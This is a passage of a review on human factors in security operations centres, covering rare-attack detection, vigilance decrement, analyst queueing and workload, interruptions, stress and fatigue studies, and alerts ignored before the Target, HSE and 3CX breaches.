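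Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in *Hacking The Human*, tested whether people miss more attacks when attacks are rare. Participants in a simulated clerical job handled 300 emails containing sensitive personal information, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. Attacks at the 1% rate were significantly more likely to succeed, and accuracy fell roughly logarithmically as attacks became rarer. Participants also responded most slowly to the rarest attacks. According to Roden, thirty participants in three groups worked at their own pace for about an hour, looking for phishing messages and malicious attachments. The security company Kaspersky reports 33 participants, all students.

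Each participant in the 1% group would have seen only about three attack emails, so the whole group's result depends on around thirty of them. Everyone had also practised on 20 emails, ten of which were attacks, so the real task must have seemed unusually quiet to the 1% group. That could have exaggerated the effect. The task was also closer to an office worker's than an analyst's, because an email user has other work to do and isn't looking through a list that software has already marked as suspicious.

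Sawyer and Hancock found that as automation removes more attacks, people become worse at catching those that remain, a result they call the "prevalence paradox". People miss a larger share of the attacks that reach them, but the total number they miss can still fall. Suppose people catch 90 of 100 attacks without a filter. If a filter removes 95 and people then catch only 70% of the other five, one or two attacks succeed instead of ten. The filter still helps, though less than its maker would predict if they assumed people would still catch 90%.

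The proportion of real threats that people see in training can affect how well they detect threats later, even after that proportion changes. Dutt and colleagues (2012), as summarised by Layman and Roden, trained one group on simulated alerts of which 52% were real threats and another on alerts of which 12% were. Both groups then judged a set in which 32% were real. The group that had seen more threats detected more of them and raised fewer false alarms, so it was better at telling the two apart, not just more willing to report a threat. *The event rate context in vigilance*, an older laboratory study, found that early exposure to frequent signals also improved later detection, but only when events came quickly. A new analyst who sees almost no real attacks in the first months may therefore never get good at recognising them.

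The low-prevalence effect is difficult to distinguish from the cry-wolf effect in a working SOC, because raising the share of real attacks among a tool's alerts also improves the tool's track record. An experiment could hold the overall share of attacks constant and vary how many of them each of two tools reported. If analysts responded differently to the two tools, that would be a cry-wolf effect. If the researchers instead changed the overall share and performance changed equally for both tools, the cause would be prevalence.

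### Time on watch

Unlike the other two effects, the vigilance decrement can appear within a single watch while the source and the share of attacks stay the same. Comparing the first ten minutes of a watch with the last ten, and then with the first ten after a rest, would distinguish it from learned distrust, which rest does not remove.

The research began with British radar operators in the Second World War, who started to miss signals after about half an hour. Norman Mackworth reproduced the problem with a pointer that moved round a blank clock face in small steps and occasionally took a double step. Guidetti, Speelman and Bouhlas (2023), in *A review of cyber vigilance tasks for network defense*, report that observers' detection of the double steps fell by 10% in the first 30 minutes. They found only three versions of this test designed around computer security, all from US Air Force research.

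McIntire and colleagues created the earliest of the three in 2013 and tested it on 20 military and civilian cyber defenders in four 40-minute sessions. The defenders watched for three memorised suspicious network addresses and for a traffic graph crossing a red line. As their performance declined over time, their blinking and pupil size changed. In 2015 Mancuso and colleagues asked participants to find records that matched at least three of four features of a fictitious hacker's activity. The display coloured these records purple or red, and Guidetti and colleagues point out that participants could therefore have searched for the colours and ignored the features.

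Sawyer, Finomore and colleagues (2016), in *Cyber Vigilance*, give the most detailed results. They paid 24 volunteers from an Air Force base and the surrounding area to watch scrolling lists of network addresses for 40 minutes. The volunteers had three seconds to press a key when a new address and port number matched one already in the same column. The researchers varied how often the display updated and how many updates contained a match, with six people in each condition. Average detection stayed close to 80% for the first half hour, then fell to 69% in the last ten minutes.

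| Updates a minute | Updates with a signal | Detected in first 10 minutes | Detected in last 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5% | 87.5% | 75.0% |
| 8 | 20% | 95.8% | 80.2% |
| 16 | 5% | 60.4% | 43.8% |
| 16 | 20% | 77.1% | 77.6% |

Doubling the pace reduced detection more than time on task did, especially for rare signals. One group showed no decline. The samples were very small. In the slow condition with rare signals, six people saw four signals each in ten minutes, so the fall from 87.5% to 75% amounts to three more missed signals. The volunteers pressed the key wrongly less than 1% of the time, and the researchers did not analyse those errors, so the results do not show whether sensitivity or criterion changed. *Target Probability, Response Demands, and the Vigilance Decrement* links the decrement to both, because observers discriminated less well over time and also became more reluctant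 to respond.

The Air Force test differs greatly from triage. It required no security knowledge, and a computer could have matched the addresses. The researchers acknowledge this and say the task represents a new attack that no detection rule covers yet. They recommend 30-minute shifts, which might suit someone who must watch a live display continuously. But triage analysts mostly work through a queue at their own pace, moving between tools and types of problem, and that variety may protect their attention.

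The Western Australian Cyber Defense Task is more realistic. Guidetti, Speelman and Bouhlas (2023), in *The WACDT, a modern vigilance task for network defense*, tested it on 25 people from a security research organisation and a pool of trainee government analysts, who had five to six years' experience on average. They worked across three screens for an hour. On the left they watched 16 icons for a flicker, which meant someone had touched a decoy file. In the centre they rated a queue of alerts using priorities they had memorised, and on the right they reported any network address that had caused too many alerts. Everyone did two versions, one that stayed at maximum difficulty throughout and one that started easy and became harder.

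The researchers expected performance to decline in both versions of the task. It declined for 24 of the 25 participants in the version that became harder, but improved for 24 of the 25 in the version that was hard from the start. The paper presents the task as a valid test of vigilance, but difficulty and practice explain the results at least as well. By the end of the version that became harder, the left screen was showing twice as many events a minute and their flicker was close to the limit of what people can see, so performance could have fallen without any loss of attention. In the steady version, practice apparently outweighed any decline over the hour on watch. The scores also combine misses and false alarms, so they cannot separate sensitivity from criterion.

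*Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task* notes that hundreds of laboratory studies have replicated the vigilance decrement, sometimes within five minutes, but it found very little change in a task that required thought rather than perception. The decrement is therefore more likely to affect an operator watching a quiet display than an analyst investigating one alert after another.

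### Why skipping an alert can make sense

Someone who stops opening a type of alert that has never mattered may be making a good decision. Signal detection theory gives the threshold that minimises the expected cost of errors. If *p* is the share of these alerts that are real attacks, *K*ₑ the cost of a needless escalation and *K*ₘ the cost of a missed attack, the best criterion is

$$c^{*} = \frac{1}{d'}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\times\frac{K_e}{K_m}\right)$$

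For the new analyst, whose *d′* is 2.56, the starting criterion of 0 is best if half the alerts are real and both errors do equal harm. If only 1% are real, the best criterion rises to about 1.8. At that threshold, the analyst would minimise total harm while escalating roughly one harmless alert in a thousand and only 30% of the real attacks. With 1% of alerts real, a criterion of 0 would be best only if a miss did 99 times as much harm as a needless escalation.

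Missed attacks often do enough harm to justify escalating doubtful alerts. But a needless escalation does more harm when a security operations centre is busy, so an analyst with two hundred alerts waiting has better reason to skip a doubtful one than an analyst with five.

The calculation assumes that *p* stays constant, but an intruder, unlike a pair of converging aircraft, can change it. An intruder can choose a method that sets off only the alerts that everyone ignores, such as signing in through a popular VPN. Sawyer and colleagues describe a more active version, the "prevalence denial attack", in which the attacker floods a network with activity that the tools will flag but people will easily recognise as harmless. This lowers the share of real attacks among the alerts, so defenders are more likely to miss a real one. The experiments support the psychological part of this idea, though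 none tested such an attack on a working SOC.

When analysts never investigate a type of alert, they also lose the evidence that could show them skipping it is a mistake. They record no real attacks from it, so its apparent precision stays at zero however much the threat has changed.

### Alerts before three breaches

Accounts of three well-known breaches in which someone ignored an alert are mixed on whether fatigue was the cause, although laboratory results might suggest that it always is.

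In late 2013, intruders used a contractor's stolen login to enter Target's network and took about 40 million payment card numbers from the retailer's tills. *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), a US Senate Commerce Committee staff report, reconstructs the breach partly from press reports. Security software from FireEye raised alerts as the intruders installed their malware. A monitoring team in Bangalore passed the alerts to Target's security staff in Minneapolis, who did not intervene. The software could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target had turned that function off. Target confirmed the breach only after the Justice Department contacted it in December.

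Target later said its team had evaluated the activity and decided it did not warrant immediate follow-up, which suggests a triage error more than a missed alert. Fatigue may have contributed, since Target also said it logged a vast number of events every week. But neither account includes how many similar alerts the team had dismissed or how many had been false, so the popular explanation that noise hid the attack is still a guess.

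*Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), which the consultancy PwC wrote for the board of Ireland's Health Service Executive (HSE), reviews the ransomware attack of May 2021. An employee opened a malicious spreadsheet on 18 March. On 31 March, antivirus software on that computer detected two tools that ransomware gangs often use, but it was set only to monitor, so it did not block them. On 13 May, the antivirus provider emailed the HSE's security team that threats on at least 16 systems had gone unhandled since 7 May. The team asked colleagues to restart the servers, and the ransomware ran early the next morning.

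PwC found only about 15 full-time-equivalent staff in cybersecurity roles, who lacked the expertise their tasks required, and no single person responsible for cybersecurity across the organisation. These are failures of staffing and process. Analysts cannot tire of alerts that nobody is assigned to investigate, and the team's response to the final warning seems to reflect a lack of expertise more than a loss of interest.

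The 3CX case in 2023 comes closest to the cry-wolf effect, although the people who dismissed the alerts worked for 3CX, the software supplier, rather than in a customer's SOC. Intruders had planted malicious code in the company's desktop phone application, which 3CX distributed to its customers. The security company SentinelOne reported that its software began detecting the application's behaviour on 22 March. Customers raised the alerts on 3CX's support forum, where some wondered whether they were false positives. 3CX did not publicly warn customers until after another security company, CrowdStrike, identified an attack on 29 March.

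Nick Galea, 3CX's chief executive, said in an interview that security tools often flag internet phone software, so the company had not taken customers' reports very seriously. It had checked the application on VirusTotal, a service that runs files through dozens of antivirus engines, and looked no further when none of them flagged it. Past false alarms had made the company less willing to act on an alert, but it accepted the lack of alerts from other tools as a sign that the application was safe. Nothing in Galea's account suggests exhaustion or an overloaded queue. 3CX also had a process problem, because several customers' reports of the same detection stayed with product support for a week before the company began a full security investigation.

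## Queues, interruptions and competing tasks

Even an analyst who takes every alert seriously can miss an attack if the alert for it is waiting behind thirty others. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, can estimate the wait. When an analyst is near full capacity, a few more alerts or a small extra duty can add hours to it.

### One analyst as a queue

Suppose an average of λ alerts an hour reach an analyst who can investigate μ an hour. The ratio ρ = λ/μ is the analyst's utilisation, the share of working time that alerts take up. If alerts arrive at random and the time each one takes also varies at random, the average wait before the analyst opens an alert is

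$$W = \frac{\rho}{\mu - \lambda}$$

This is the M/M/1 model. The two Ms mean that arrivals and service times are memoryless, so the time already elapsed doesn't help predict the time remaining. The 1 means there is a single server, here the analyst. The formula applies only when λ is smaller than μ, because the backlog grows without limit if alerts arrive faster than the analyst can clear them.

An analyst who averages 10 minutes per alert can investigate 6 an hour. In the last column of the table, the same analyst also spends 15 minutes of every hour on a second duty, such as preparing for a satellite's next contact window. That leaves time for only 4.5 alerts an hour.

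| Alerts an hour | Utilisation from alerts alone | Average wait | Average wait with the second duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 10 minutes | 27 minutes |
| 4 | 67% | 20 minutes | 1 hour 47 minutes |
| 5 | 83% | 50 minutes | Backlog grows by 0.5 an hour |
| 5.7 | 95% | 3 hours 10 minutes | Backlog grows by 1.2 an hour |
| 7 | Over 100% | Backlog grows by 1 an hour | Backlog grows by 2.5 an hour |

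With 5 alerts an hour, the analyst is idle for ten minutes of each hour on average, but alerts still wait an average of 50 minutes. This is because alerts sometimes arrive close together, and the analyst can't use earlier idle time to handle them. At 5.7 alerts an hour, only 14% more, the average wait is nearly four times as long. If one of those alerts is about the São Paulo login, the thief could have about three hours to read the mail before the analyst gets to it.

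Although the second duty takes only 15 minutes, it makes the average wait five times as long when 4 alerts arrive an hour. At 5 alerts an hour, the analyst can no longer keep up and ends an eight-hour shift about four alerts further behind.

A sudden burst of 60 alerts adds ten hours of work, but clearing it takes about 60 working hours because the usual 5 alerts an hour keep arriving and the analyst can take only one an hour off the backlog. With the second duty, the analyst never clears it. *Predicting Tail-Risk Escalation in IDS Alert Time Series* (2026), a paper on alerts from intrusion detection systems (IDS), argues that surges like this, more than typical alert rates, cause the most serious failures in SOCs. A manager who divides the month's alerts by the month's staff hours would not see the problem.

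### What the model leaves out

The formula gives a long-run average. A queue running close to capacity can take days to build up to that average, so a shift that starts with an empty queue will do better than the average and one that inherits a backlog will do worse.

The model also assumes that the analyst takes alerts in order of arrival. Suppose that one of the five alerts each hour is urgent and goes to the front of the queue. Urgent alerts then wait 10 minutes on average, while the others wait an hour. The average across all alerts is still 50 minutes, because changing the order does not reduce the work. Priorities help when the labels are right, but a real attack with a low-priority label waits longer than it would if alerts were taken in order of arrival.

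Some alerts have the same cause. The intruder at the NCSA set off 1,069 alerts by trying to log in to other machines, and an analyst who understood one of them could have explained the rest. A burst of 60 alerts may therefore take ten hours or ten minutes to investigate, and the analyst has to open several to find out which.

People also hurry when a queue gets long. If the analyst with 5 alerts an hour spends eight minutes on each instead of ten, the average wait falls from 50 minutes to 16, which is a strong incentive to skip a check or two. An alert counts as finished in the model whether or not the decision was correct, as it does in a SOC that judges its analysts by how quickly they close tickets.

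### How analysts shed load

When analysts cannot keep up by working faster, they start skipping work. Ndichu and colleagues report that analysts write blanket suppression rules, skim alerts by severity and rely too heavily on the severity scores their tools assign. Analysts also close alerts in bulk or postpone them. These shortcuts can be reasonable on a busy day, but each hides a different kind of attack.

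An analyst who skims by severity opens only the alerts that a tool has marked high or critical. The rule's writer usually chose that mark by judging how serious such activity is in general, without knowing whether it would happen on a test machine or the payroll server. Analysts who skim this way miss attacks made up of unremarkable steps, such as logging in with the right password, searching shared folders and copying files with the company's own software. Ghadermazi, Shah and Jajodia (2024), in *Machine Learning and Optimization Framework for Efficient Alert Management*, cite research on adversaries who exploit such rankings.

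Closing in bulk means selecting every alert of one type, perhaps after opening two or three, and giving them all the same explanation. This works well when the alerts have one cause, but it hides an attack that resembles a common benign trigger, such as an attacker's login among 200 from employees on the same VPN. If one alert in 200 is real, an analyst who opens three at random has a 1.5% chance of opening it.

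Suppressing a whole class of alerts saves the most time, but the filter often stays in place after the busy period ends. A filter that ignores the company's own vulnerability scanner, for example, will also hide an intruder who has taken over the scanner. Ghadermazi and colleagues built a version of this shortcut into their alert-management software, which discards an alert if analysts have dealt with the same machine in the past two days. In a week of one organisation's data, the software removed about 11,000 of 29,789 alert emails this way. Most may well have been repeats, but an intruder who survived the clean-up could go unnoticed for up to two days. The researchers set the time limit partly because repairs sometimes fail.

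Deferring an alert is less safe than it seems, because an attack can continue while the alert waits in the queue. The delay does little harm if the intruder plans to stay for months, but an attacker who encrypts files within hours will have finished before anyone looks. Deferral can also become permanent if new alerts keep taking up all the analyst's time. The old ones then stay at the bottom of the queue until someone closes them for being old.

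These shortcuts also distort the SOC's records. Deferred alerts show up in the backlog and unopened ones count as uninvestigated, but alerts closed in bulk look the same as alerts that an analyst checked. Suppressed alerts may leave no record. A SOC could therefore cut its backlog to zero without investigating any more alerts than before.

### Interruptions and task switching

Interruptions can make the remaining work worse as well as taking up time, which is the only effect of a second duty in the queueing model. Vieane, Funke and colleagues (2017), in *Task Interruptions Undermine Cyber Defense*, tested this in a simulation of a network analyst's job. Emails interrupted some participants between alerts and others in the middle of an investigation, while a control group received none. Both interrupted groups took longer to complete alerts, and those interrupted during an investigation also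 judged the threat less accurately afterwards.

The delay from interruptions alone matters when an analyst is close to capacity. If an analyst receives five alerts an hour and interruptions lengthen the average investigation from ten minutes to eleven, the average time an alert waits before being investigated rises from 50 minutes to two hours.

The loss of accuracy is probably related to how much analysts must keep in their heads. In *Addressing Human Factors Gaps in Cyber Defense* (Vieane, Funke and colleagues, 2016), a conference panel, Vincent Mancuso notes that because security tools are poorly connected, analysts have to hold the links between the tools' records in working memory or write them down. An email that arrives between two alerts disrupts little of this, but one that arrives halfway through an alert can make the analyst forget which machine the last address belonged to.

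General laboratory studies have measured more precisely how long people take to resume a task. Altmann and Trafton, in *Task Interruption*, found that people took 3.8 seconds to restart a computer task after an interruption, against 1.9 seconds between actions without one. The difference hardly matters in a ten-minute investigation, but it can grow. In three experiments with interruptions of up to a minute, Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis, in *The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals*, found that people took longer to resume after longer and more demanding interruptions. They attributed the delay partly to people's fading memory of the original goal. A twenty-minute call about a faulty antenna would presumably cause a longer delay, but how much longer can't be calculated from these experiments.

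Sometimes people never resume an interrupted task. Dodhia and Dismukes (2009), in *Interruptions Create Prospective Memory Tasks*, explain this as a failure of prospective memory, which is remembering to do something later. An abrupt interruption may leave no time to form a clear intention to return. In a SOC, failing to return to a ticket could be worse than never starting it, because a ticket with an analyst's name on it looks as if someone is dealing with it.

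Holding other information in mind also makes attacks harder to spot. In experiments described by Binghamton University, 977 participants looked for phishing messages while memorising numbers or details of their work. They detected far fewer when the memory task was demanding, although short reminders about the risk helped. Security was a side task for these participants, as it is for office workers, so the results may apply better to a satellite operator than to a full-time analyst.

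Security alerts often interrupt satellite operators during other tasks. Jenkins, Anderson and colleagues (2016), in *More Harm Than Good?*, attribute the harmful effects of messages that interrupt computer users to dual-task interference, in which two tasks compete for the same mental capacity. An alert that appears while an operator is checking a command could therefore make the operator worse at both checking the command and deciding what to do about the alert.

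Switching between tasks too rarely is also dangerous. Christopher Wickens, on the same panel as Mancuso, notes that analysts must switch between screens, message threads and explanations of what an intruder is doing. Too much switching breaks the continuity of an investigation, but too little causes cognitive tunnelling, where a person focuses on one problem and neglects the rest. For example, an analyst who ignored every interruption while finishing a minor case would learn about a major one late.

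### Supervising several automated systems

Much of the research on how many machines one person can supervise comes from robots and drones. Its central measure is fan-out, the number of machines that one operator can handle. If a machine can work alone for a neglect time *NT* before its performance drops too far, and then needs the operator for an interaction time *IT*, then

$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{NT + IT}{IT} = \frac{NT}{IT} + 1$$

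If each drone can fly alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of attention, one operator can manage ten drones (a fan-out of ten), attending to the other nine while each one flies alone. This assumes that the drones need attention one at a time and that the operator notices at once, so no drone has to wait.

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, added waiting times to the formula and tested it in a drone simulation. The predicted fan-out fell by up to 67%, which would reduce a prediction of ten drones to about three. The main cause was loss of situation awareness, the operator's grasp of what is happening and what will happen next. A drone could wait because the operator had not realised that it needed anything. Predicted capacity still fell by 36% under management by exception, in which the automation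 proceeds unless the operator steps in, and the operator still had to notice the exceptional decisions.

More recent drone research also finds low limits for complex work. Barr, Levy and colleagues (2025), in *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration*, cite a study in which people worked well with two drones, but even experienced operators struggled with three or more in complex settings. In their own search-and-rescue simulation, software advises the operator on what to do next. In an early trial, the advice and the drones' alerts appeared in separate tabs. Operators felt under pressure to answer the many alerts and often missed important advice, so the researchers put both in one list, in different colours.

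By the same formula, an analyst could supervise six copies of a tool that investigates for 50 minutes and then needs a ten-minute review. The number would be about four if unnoticed requests reduced capacity as much as in Cummings and Mitchell's most automated condition. Fan-out may still overestimate how many tools an analyst can handle, because a detection tool keeps raising alerts while the analyst is busy, whereas a drone waiting for its operator usually creates little new work. A SOC's backlog can therefore grow far beyond the number of tools it runs.

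A limit on operators' utilisation is an alternative to a limit on the number of machines they supervise. Drone researchers often use 70% as a rule of thumb, but the queueing formula has no abrupt change at that point. *Modeling Workload Impact in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Donmez, Nehme and Cummings, 2010) reports a drone experiment with 74 participants in which vehicles waited longer for attention when operators were busier. Including this relationship in the paper's simulation made its predictions more accurate. The standard queueing model leaves the relationship out, so it probably underestimates delays for busy operators.

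The sensible limit on analyst utilisation in a SOC depends on how long an alert can safely wait. With ten-minute investigations, the M/M/1 formula gives an average wait of 30 minutes at 75% utilisation. Reducing the wait to ten minutes requires a limit of 50%, which means paying an analyst who has no alerts to work on for half the shift. If a manager fills that idle time with other duties, the longer waits will return.

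### Assigning analysts to alerts

Ankit Shah and colleagues have for years applied operations research, the mathematics of using limited resources well, to SOC staffing. *Understanding Tradeoffs Between Throughput, Quality, and Cost of Alert Analysis* (Shah, Ganesan and colleagues, 2019) describes the general problem of a manager who wants analysts to examine every alert in time and needs enough expertise on the team for them to do it well, but has a fixed budget. The group's *An Outsourcing Model for Alert Analysis in a Cybersecurity Operations Center* considers sending alerts to outside analysts as needed, because hiring enough permanent staff to meet ever-growing demand would cost too much.

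*Two Can Play That Game* (Shah, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) describes a model of the SOC at the US Army Research Laboratory. About 1,919 alerts arrive each hour and the regular analysts can inspect 1,920, a utilisation of 99.95%. Each inspection takes about 15 seconds, and the analyst only decides whether the alert needs a closer look. Because every inspection takes the same time, the average wait is half what the M/M/1 formula would give. But the team has only one inspection an hour to spare, so it would need about 1,000 hours to clear 1,000 extra alerts without help.

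The SOC considers an average of one hour to handle an alert ideal and more than four hours unacceptable. To stay within that limit, the manager can call in up to ten extra analysts in any hour, with a budget of 28,800 additional inspections over two weeks, or about 120 analyst-hours. Deciding when to call them in is difficult because a manager who uses the budget on a small backlog on Monday may have nothing left for a surge the following week.

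The group trained a program to make this decision by reinforcement learning, in which it learns from rewards and penalties over many simulated runs. Each hour the program receives the size of the backlog, the time left and the remaining budget. It gets a penalty once the backlog passes 1,175 alerts, which corresponds to the one-hour target, and a reward for keeping some budget in reserve. The researchers also tried a simple rule that calls in just enough help whenever the backlog passes a set limit. In simulations with deliberate floods of alerts, the rule kept delays under four hours, but they grew longer than under the trained program. A manager might still prefer the rule because it is easier to understand.

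The program minimises delay and treats every alert alike, so it does not account for whether the analysts' decisions are correct. Ghadermazi and colleagues review other work that ranks alerts by risk or tries to minimise the number of important alerts left unexamined at the end of a shift. None of these goals is quite the same as catching the most attacks.

Ghadermazi and colleagues try to match alerts to analysts' skills. At the SOC they studied, an analyst with all the relevant skills took about three minutes per alert, while one with none of them took six. Their software groups similar alerts and assigns the groups to analysts to minimise mismatches. In one eight-hour shift, 931 alerts needed at least 2,793 minutes of work, but the five analysts had only 2,400 minutes between them, so no assignment could have cleared the queue.

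They compared their method with one that ranks alerts by risk and deals them out to analysts in turn. In simulated assignments of real alerts, their method handled 680 alerts in a single shift, against 529 for the other. Over a week with ten analysts, it left a backlog of 1,871 instead of 4,757. The paper's abstract attributes this 60% reduction to an eight-hour shift, but the single-shift results show a reduction of about 38%. The backlog also grew every day under both methods, so better matching slowed the overload but did not end it. Because the assignments were simulated, the results don't show how real analysts would respond to software that assigns their work. Ndichu and colleagues find a similar gap across research on AI alert screening, where few of the main studies provide evidence from working SOCs.

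Specialisation also has a drawback that these comparisons do not isolate. When two analysts each receive 5 alerts an hour in separate queues, an alert waits 50 minutes on average. If they share one queue of 10 alerts an hour, the average wait falls to about 23 minutes, because neither analyst sits idle while the other has a backlog. Splitting alerts by skill loses some of that advantage unless analysts who run out of their own alerts help with their colleagues' alerts, even if they handle those more slowly.

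## Stress and fatigue during cyber operations

Acute stress can affect thinking within minutes, and fatigue builds up over hours, but the queueing models assume that an analyst works as fast in the tenth hour of an incident as in the first. Psychologists have tested how well people perform under stress, mostly on laboratory tasks. Researchers studying security staff have more often asked them how tired or frustrated they feel, which doesn't measure how well they perform.

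### What acute stress does to thinking

Shields et al. combined 51 experiments with 2,486 participants in a 2016 meta-analysis. The experimenters put some people under stress, for example by having them perform in front of evaluators or endure painful cold, and compared their test scores with those of an unstressed group. The table gives the average difference in standard deviations. The last column converts this into where the average stressed person would have ranked in the unstressed group, assuming scores follow a bell curve.

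| Ability | Effect of stress | Equivalent percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory, all tests | −0.20 | 42nd |
| Working memory, most demanding tests | −0.30 | 38th |
| Switching between tasks or rules | −0.30 | 38th |
| Ignoring irrelevant information | −0.21 | 42nd |
| Stopping an automatic response | +0.30 | 62nd |

These effects are modest, and the result for switching comes from only six studies. Stress had no significant effect on the less demanding memory tests, so it might have little effect on an analyst closing a familiar benign trigger and more on one keeping track of five compromised machines. Working memory also got worse as more time passed since the stress began. The meta-analysis left out experiments in which people did two tasks at once, so it may understate the effect on someone who is also flying a satellite.

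These results only partly support the common claim that stress narrows attention. Narrowed attention should make distractions easier to ignore, but the stressed participants found them harder to ignore. In *The effects of acute stress on core executive functions*, Dang (2017) argued that Shields et al. had put some of the tests in the wrong categories, which could make the last two rows of the table misleading. Shields (2017) replied in *Response* that the categories followed earlier research. The dispute has less bearing on the findings about working memory and switching.

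There is only indirect evidence that stressed people commit too early to one explanation. *Balancing Automatic-Controlled Behaviors and Emotional-Salience States* describes a separate meta-analysis of decisions under uncertainty, which suggested that stress may lead people to choose without considering all the options. Those decisions involved rewards and risks, which is a different problem from diagnosing an intrusion. Still, an analyst who has attributed the São Paulo login to a VPN and is finding it harder than usual to switch between ideas could plausibly be slow to drop that explanation.

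Communication probably suffers for similar reasons. An analyst who briefs a manager has to remember the technical details while working out which of them the manager needs, so a weaker working memory could make the analyst leave some out. This is an inference from the memory results, since the meta-analysis covered tests of individual thinking, not conversations.

### Whether some stress helps

In Conklin and colleagues' summary of the research on stress, performance rises with stress up to a point and then falls. The graph of this pattern, an upside-down U, is usually named after Robert Yerkes and John Dodson, who published experiments in 1908 on mice that learned to avoid electric shocks.

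They found that mice learned easy tasks best with strong shocks and hard tasks best with milder ones. *The Temporal Dynamics Model of Emotional Memory Processing* criticises a later graph by the psychologist Donald Hebb, which showed a single curve and left out task difficulty. Hancock and Ganey (2003), in *From the Inverted-U to the Extended-U*, add that research on animals learning under compulsion is only tangentially related to how people perform under stress. Corbett (2015), in *From law to folklore*, finds no empirical basis for applying the curve to stress at work and advises managers against manipulating stress to improve performance.

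The meta-analysis also gives managers no reason to add stress to improve performance. More severe stress was associated with a larger loss of working memory, although the analysis was linear and could have missed a benefit from mild stress. Stress did more harm on demanding memory tests, which agrees with Yerkes and Dodson's original findings. People can also perform badly when too little is happening, but the vigilance decrement explains that.

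### Fatigue and frustration at the NSA

Celeste Lyn Paul and Josiah Dykstra studied operators during real operations at the US National Security Agency (NSA). *Cyber Operations Stress Survey (COSS)* describes the short questionnaire they developed for this. Operators rated their fatigue and frustration immediately before and after an operation, using a fatigue scale developed by the US Air Force for pilots and the frustration scale from the NASA-TLX. After the operation, operators also answered the other five NASA-TLX questions, on mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort and how successful they had been.

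The researchers added questions about working hours, days off and how well the team had worked together. They dropped a question about caffeine after a pilot version showed no clear relationship between caffeine and stress or fatigue. At four sites, 126 volunteers completed 361 surveys. Data collection lasted three to five weeks at each site. The average operation took 5.12 hours.

Both ratings rose significantly. Paul and Dykstra's presentation slides, *Understanding Cognitive Stress in Tactical Cyber Operations*, give the averages on the 20-point scales.

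| Rating | Before | After | Rise as a share of the scale | Rise relative to the starting value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | 6.19 | 9.47 | 16% | 53% |
| Frustration | 6.57 | 9.02 | 12% | 37% |

The reported increases of 16% and 12% are shares of the whole scale. If the seven descriptions on the fatigue scale are evenly spaced, the average operator went from about "okay, somewhat fresh" to about "a little tired, less than fresh", which is a real change but far from exhaustion.

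The evidence on workload is weaker. Paul and Dykstra, in *Understanding Operator Fatigue, Frustration, and Cognitive Workload in Tactical Cybersecurity Operations*, state that workload also increased significantly during an operation. But operators rated the other aspects of workload only at the end, so the survey cannot show a change from start to finish. Operators did rate longer operations as more demanding. The correlations between an operation's length and these ratings were at most 0.38, so length accounted for at most about 14% of the variation in any of them.

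The overall workload score was 44.55 out of 100, but this seems to include a scoring error. It is the average of the six ratings on the slides, with a high rating for success counted as high workload. The NASA-TLX normally counts high success as low workload, which would lower the score to about 38. Dykstra and Paul compare their score with 52 for a network triage task and 40 for escalating incidents, but the comparison is doubtful if the studies scored success differently.

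According to the slides, fatigue and frustration begin to compound after five hours. Five hours is also close to the average length of an operation, so the researchers may have divided their data there. A manager could reasonably plan a break before then, but the study does not establish five hours as a safe limit.

The study had no comparison group, and people also get tired during five hours of ordinary office work, so some of the increase may not be due to operations. The statistical tests appear to treat every survey as independent, although each operator completed nearly three on average, which makes the results look more certain than they are. But the increases are large enough that they would probably remain under a stricter analysis.

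The researchers also did not report any measure of errors. Operators rated their own success at 14.2 out of 20, and this rating was almost unrelated to how long the operation took or how demanding they found it. Paul and Dykstra conclude that operators always manage to perform, and ask what strain this puts on them. It is equally plausible that tired people judge their own work poorly, or that few operators will admit failure on a form when their workplace considers it unacceptable.

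The findings apply only partly to people who supervise security tools, because the NSA operators conducted operations rather than reviewing alert queues. Such operations use cyber capabilities to achieve a specific effect on a network, as when a team tests an organisation's defences by attacking them. The longer operators stay on the network, the more likely someone is to detect them. Dykstra and Paul contrast this with SOC work, which demands vigilance but usually involves little time pressure unless an attack is in progress. The results are therefore more relevant to an analyst chasing a live intruder than to one working through travel alerts.

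A later review, *SoK* (Phelan and Flechais, 2026), covered 57 papers on security staff and four comparable professions and found a similar difference between the causes of stress in attacking and defensive roles. Research on attacking roles mostly attributes stress to working conditions and often describes the work itself as meaningful. Research on defensive roles attributes stress to features of the work, including constant watchfulness and the invisibility of success. Limiting the length of operations would do little to relieve an analyst's sense that the work achieves nothing.

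### How well people judge their own understanding

An analyst who misunderstands an attack but feels sure about it is unlikely to ask for help. Researchers studied this kind of misjudgement in 36 cadets at the Norwegian Defence University College's Cyber Academy, and analysed data from 32 of them. The cadets worked in six teams to investigate a simulated intrusion from 8 a.m. to 10 p.m. on three consecutive days.

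Two days before the exercise, the researchers recorded each cadet's heartbeat at rest for seven minutes to measure heart-rate variability, the small differences in the time between beats. This variability partly reflects activity in brain regions that help people direct their attention and assess their own performance.

Each morning the cadets predicted how well they and their team would do, on a scale from 0% to 100%. In the evening they answered four questions about the attack, such as how severe it was and how urgently someone should act. If *P* is the prediction and *S* the percentage of correct answers, the error in a cadet's judgement is

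$$E = \frac{(S-P)^2}{100}$$

A cadet who predicted 70% and got 25% right would have an error of about 20, compared with 0.25 for a cadet who predicted 30% and got the same score.

Cadets with higher variability judged their team's understanding more accurately. Variability had a correlation of −0.38 with the error in these judgements, or −0.44 when the researchers left out the easiest question. For cadets' judgements of themselves, the correlation was significant only without that question. The half of the cadets with lower variability also reported heavier communication demands than the other half.

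The researchers took this to mean that cadets with low variability demanded more of their teammates. But the questionnaire recorded how each cadet experienced the team's workload, and teammates did not rate one another. The correlation across all 32 cadets was not significant (*p* = 0.14), so the result depends on dividing the group in half.

The way the study measured judgement could also explain some of the results. The cadets answered only 23% of the questions correctly on average, so anyone who expected to do badly would have seemed to judge well. Cadets in a better mood made higher predictions and larger errors, which fits this explanation. Each team's members also shared one score, so the findings about teams are based more on six teams than on 32 people.

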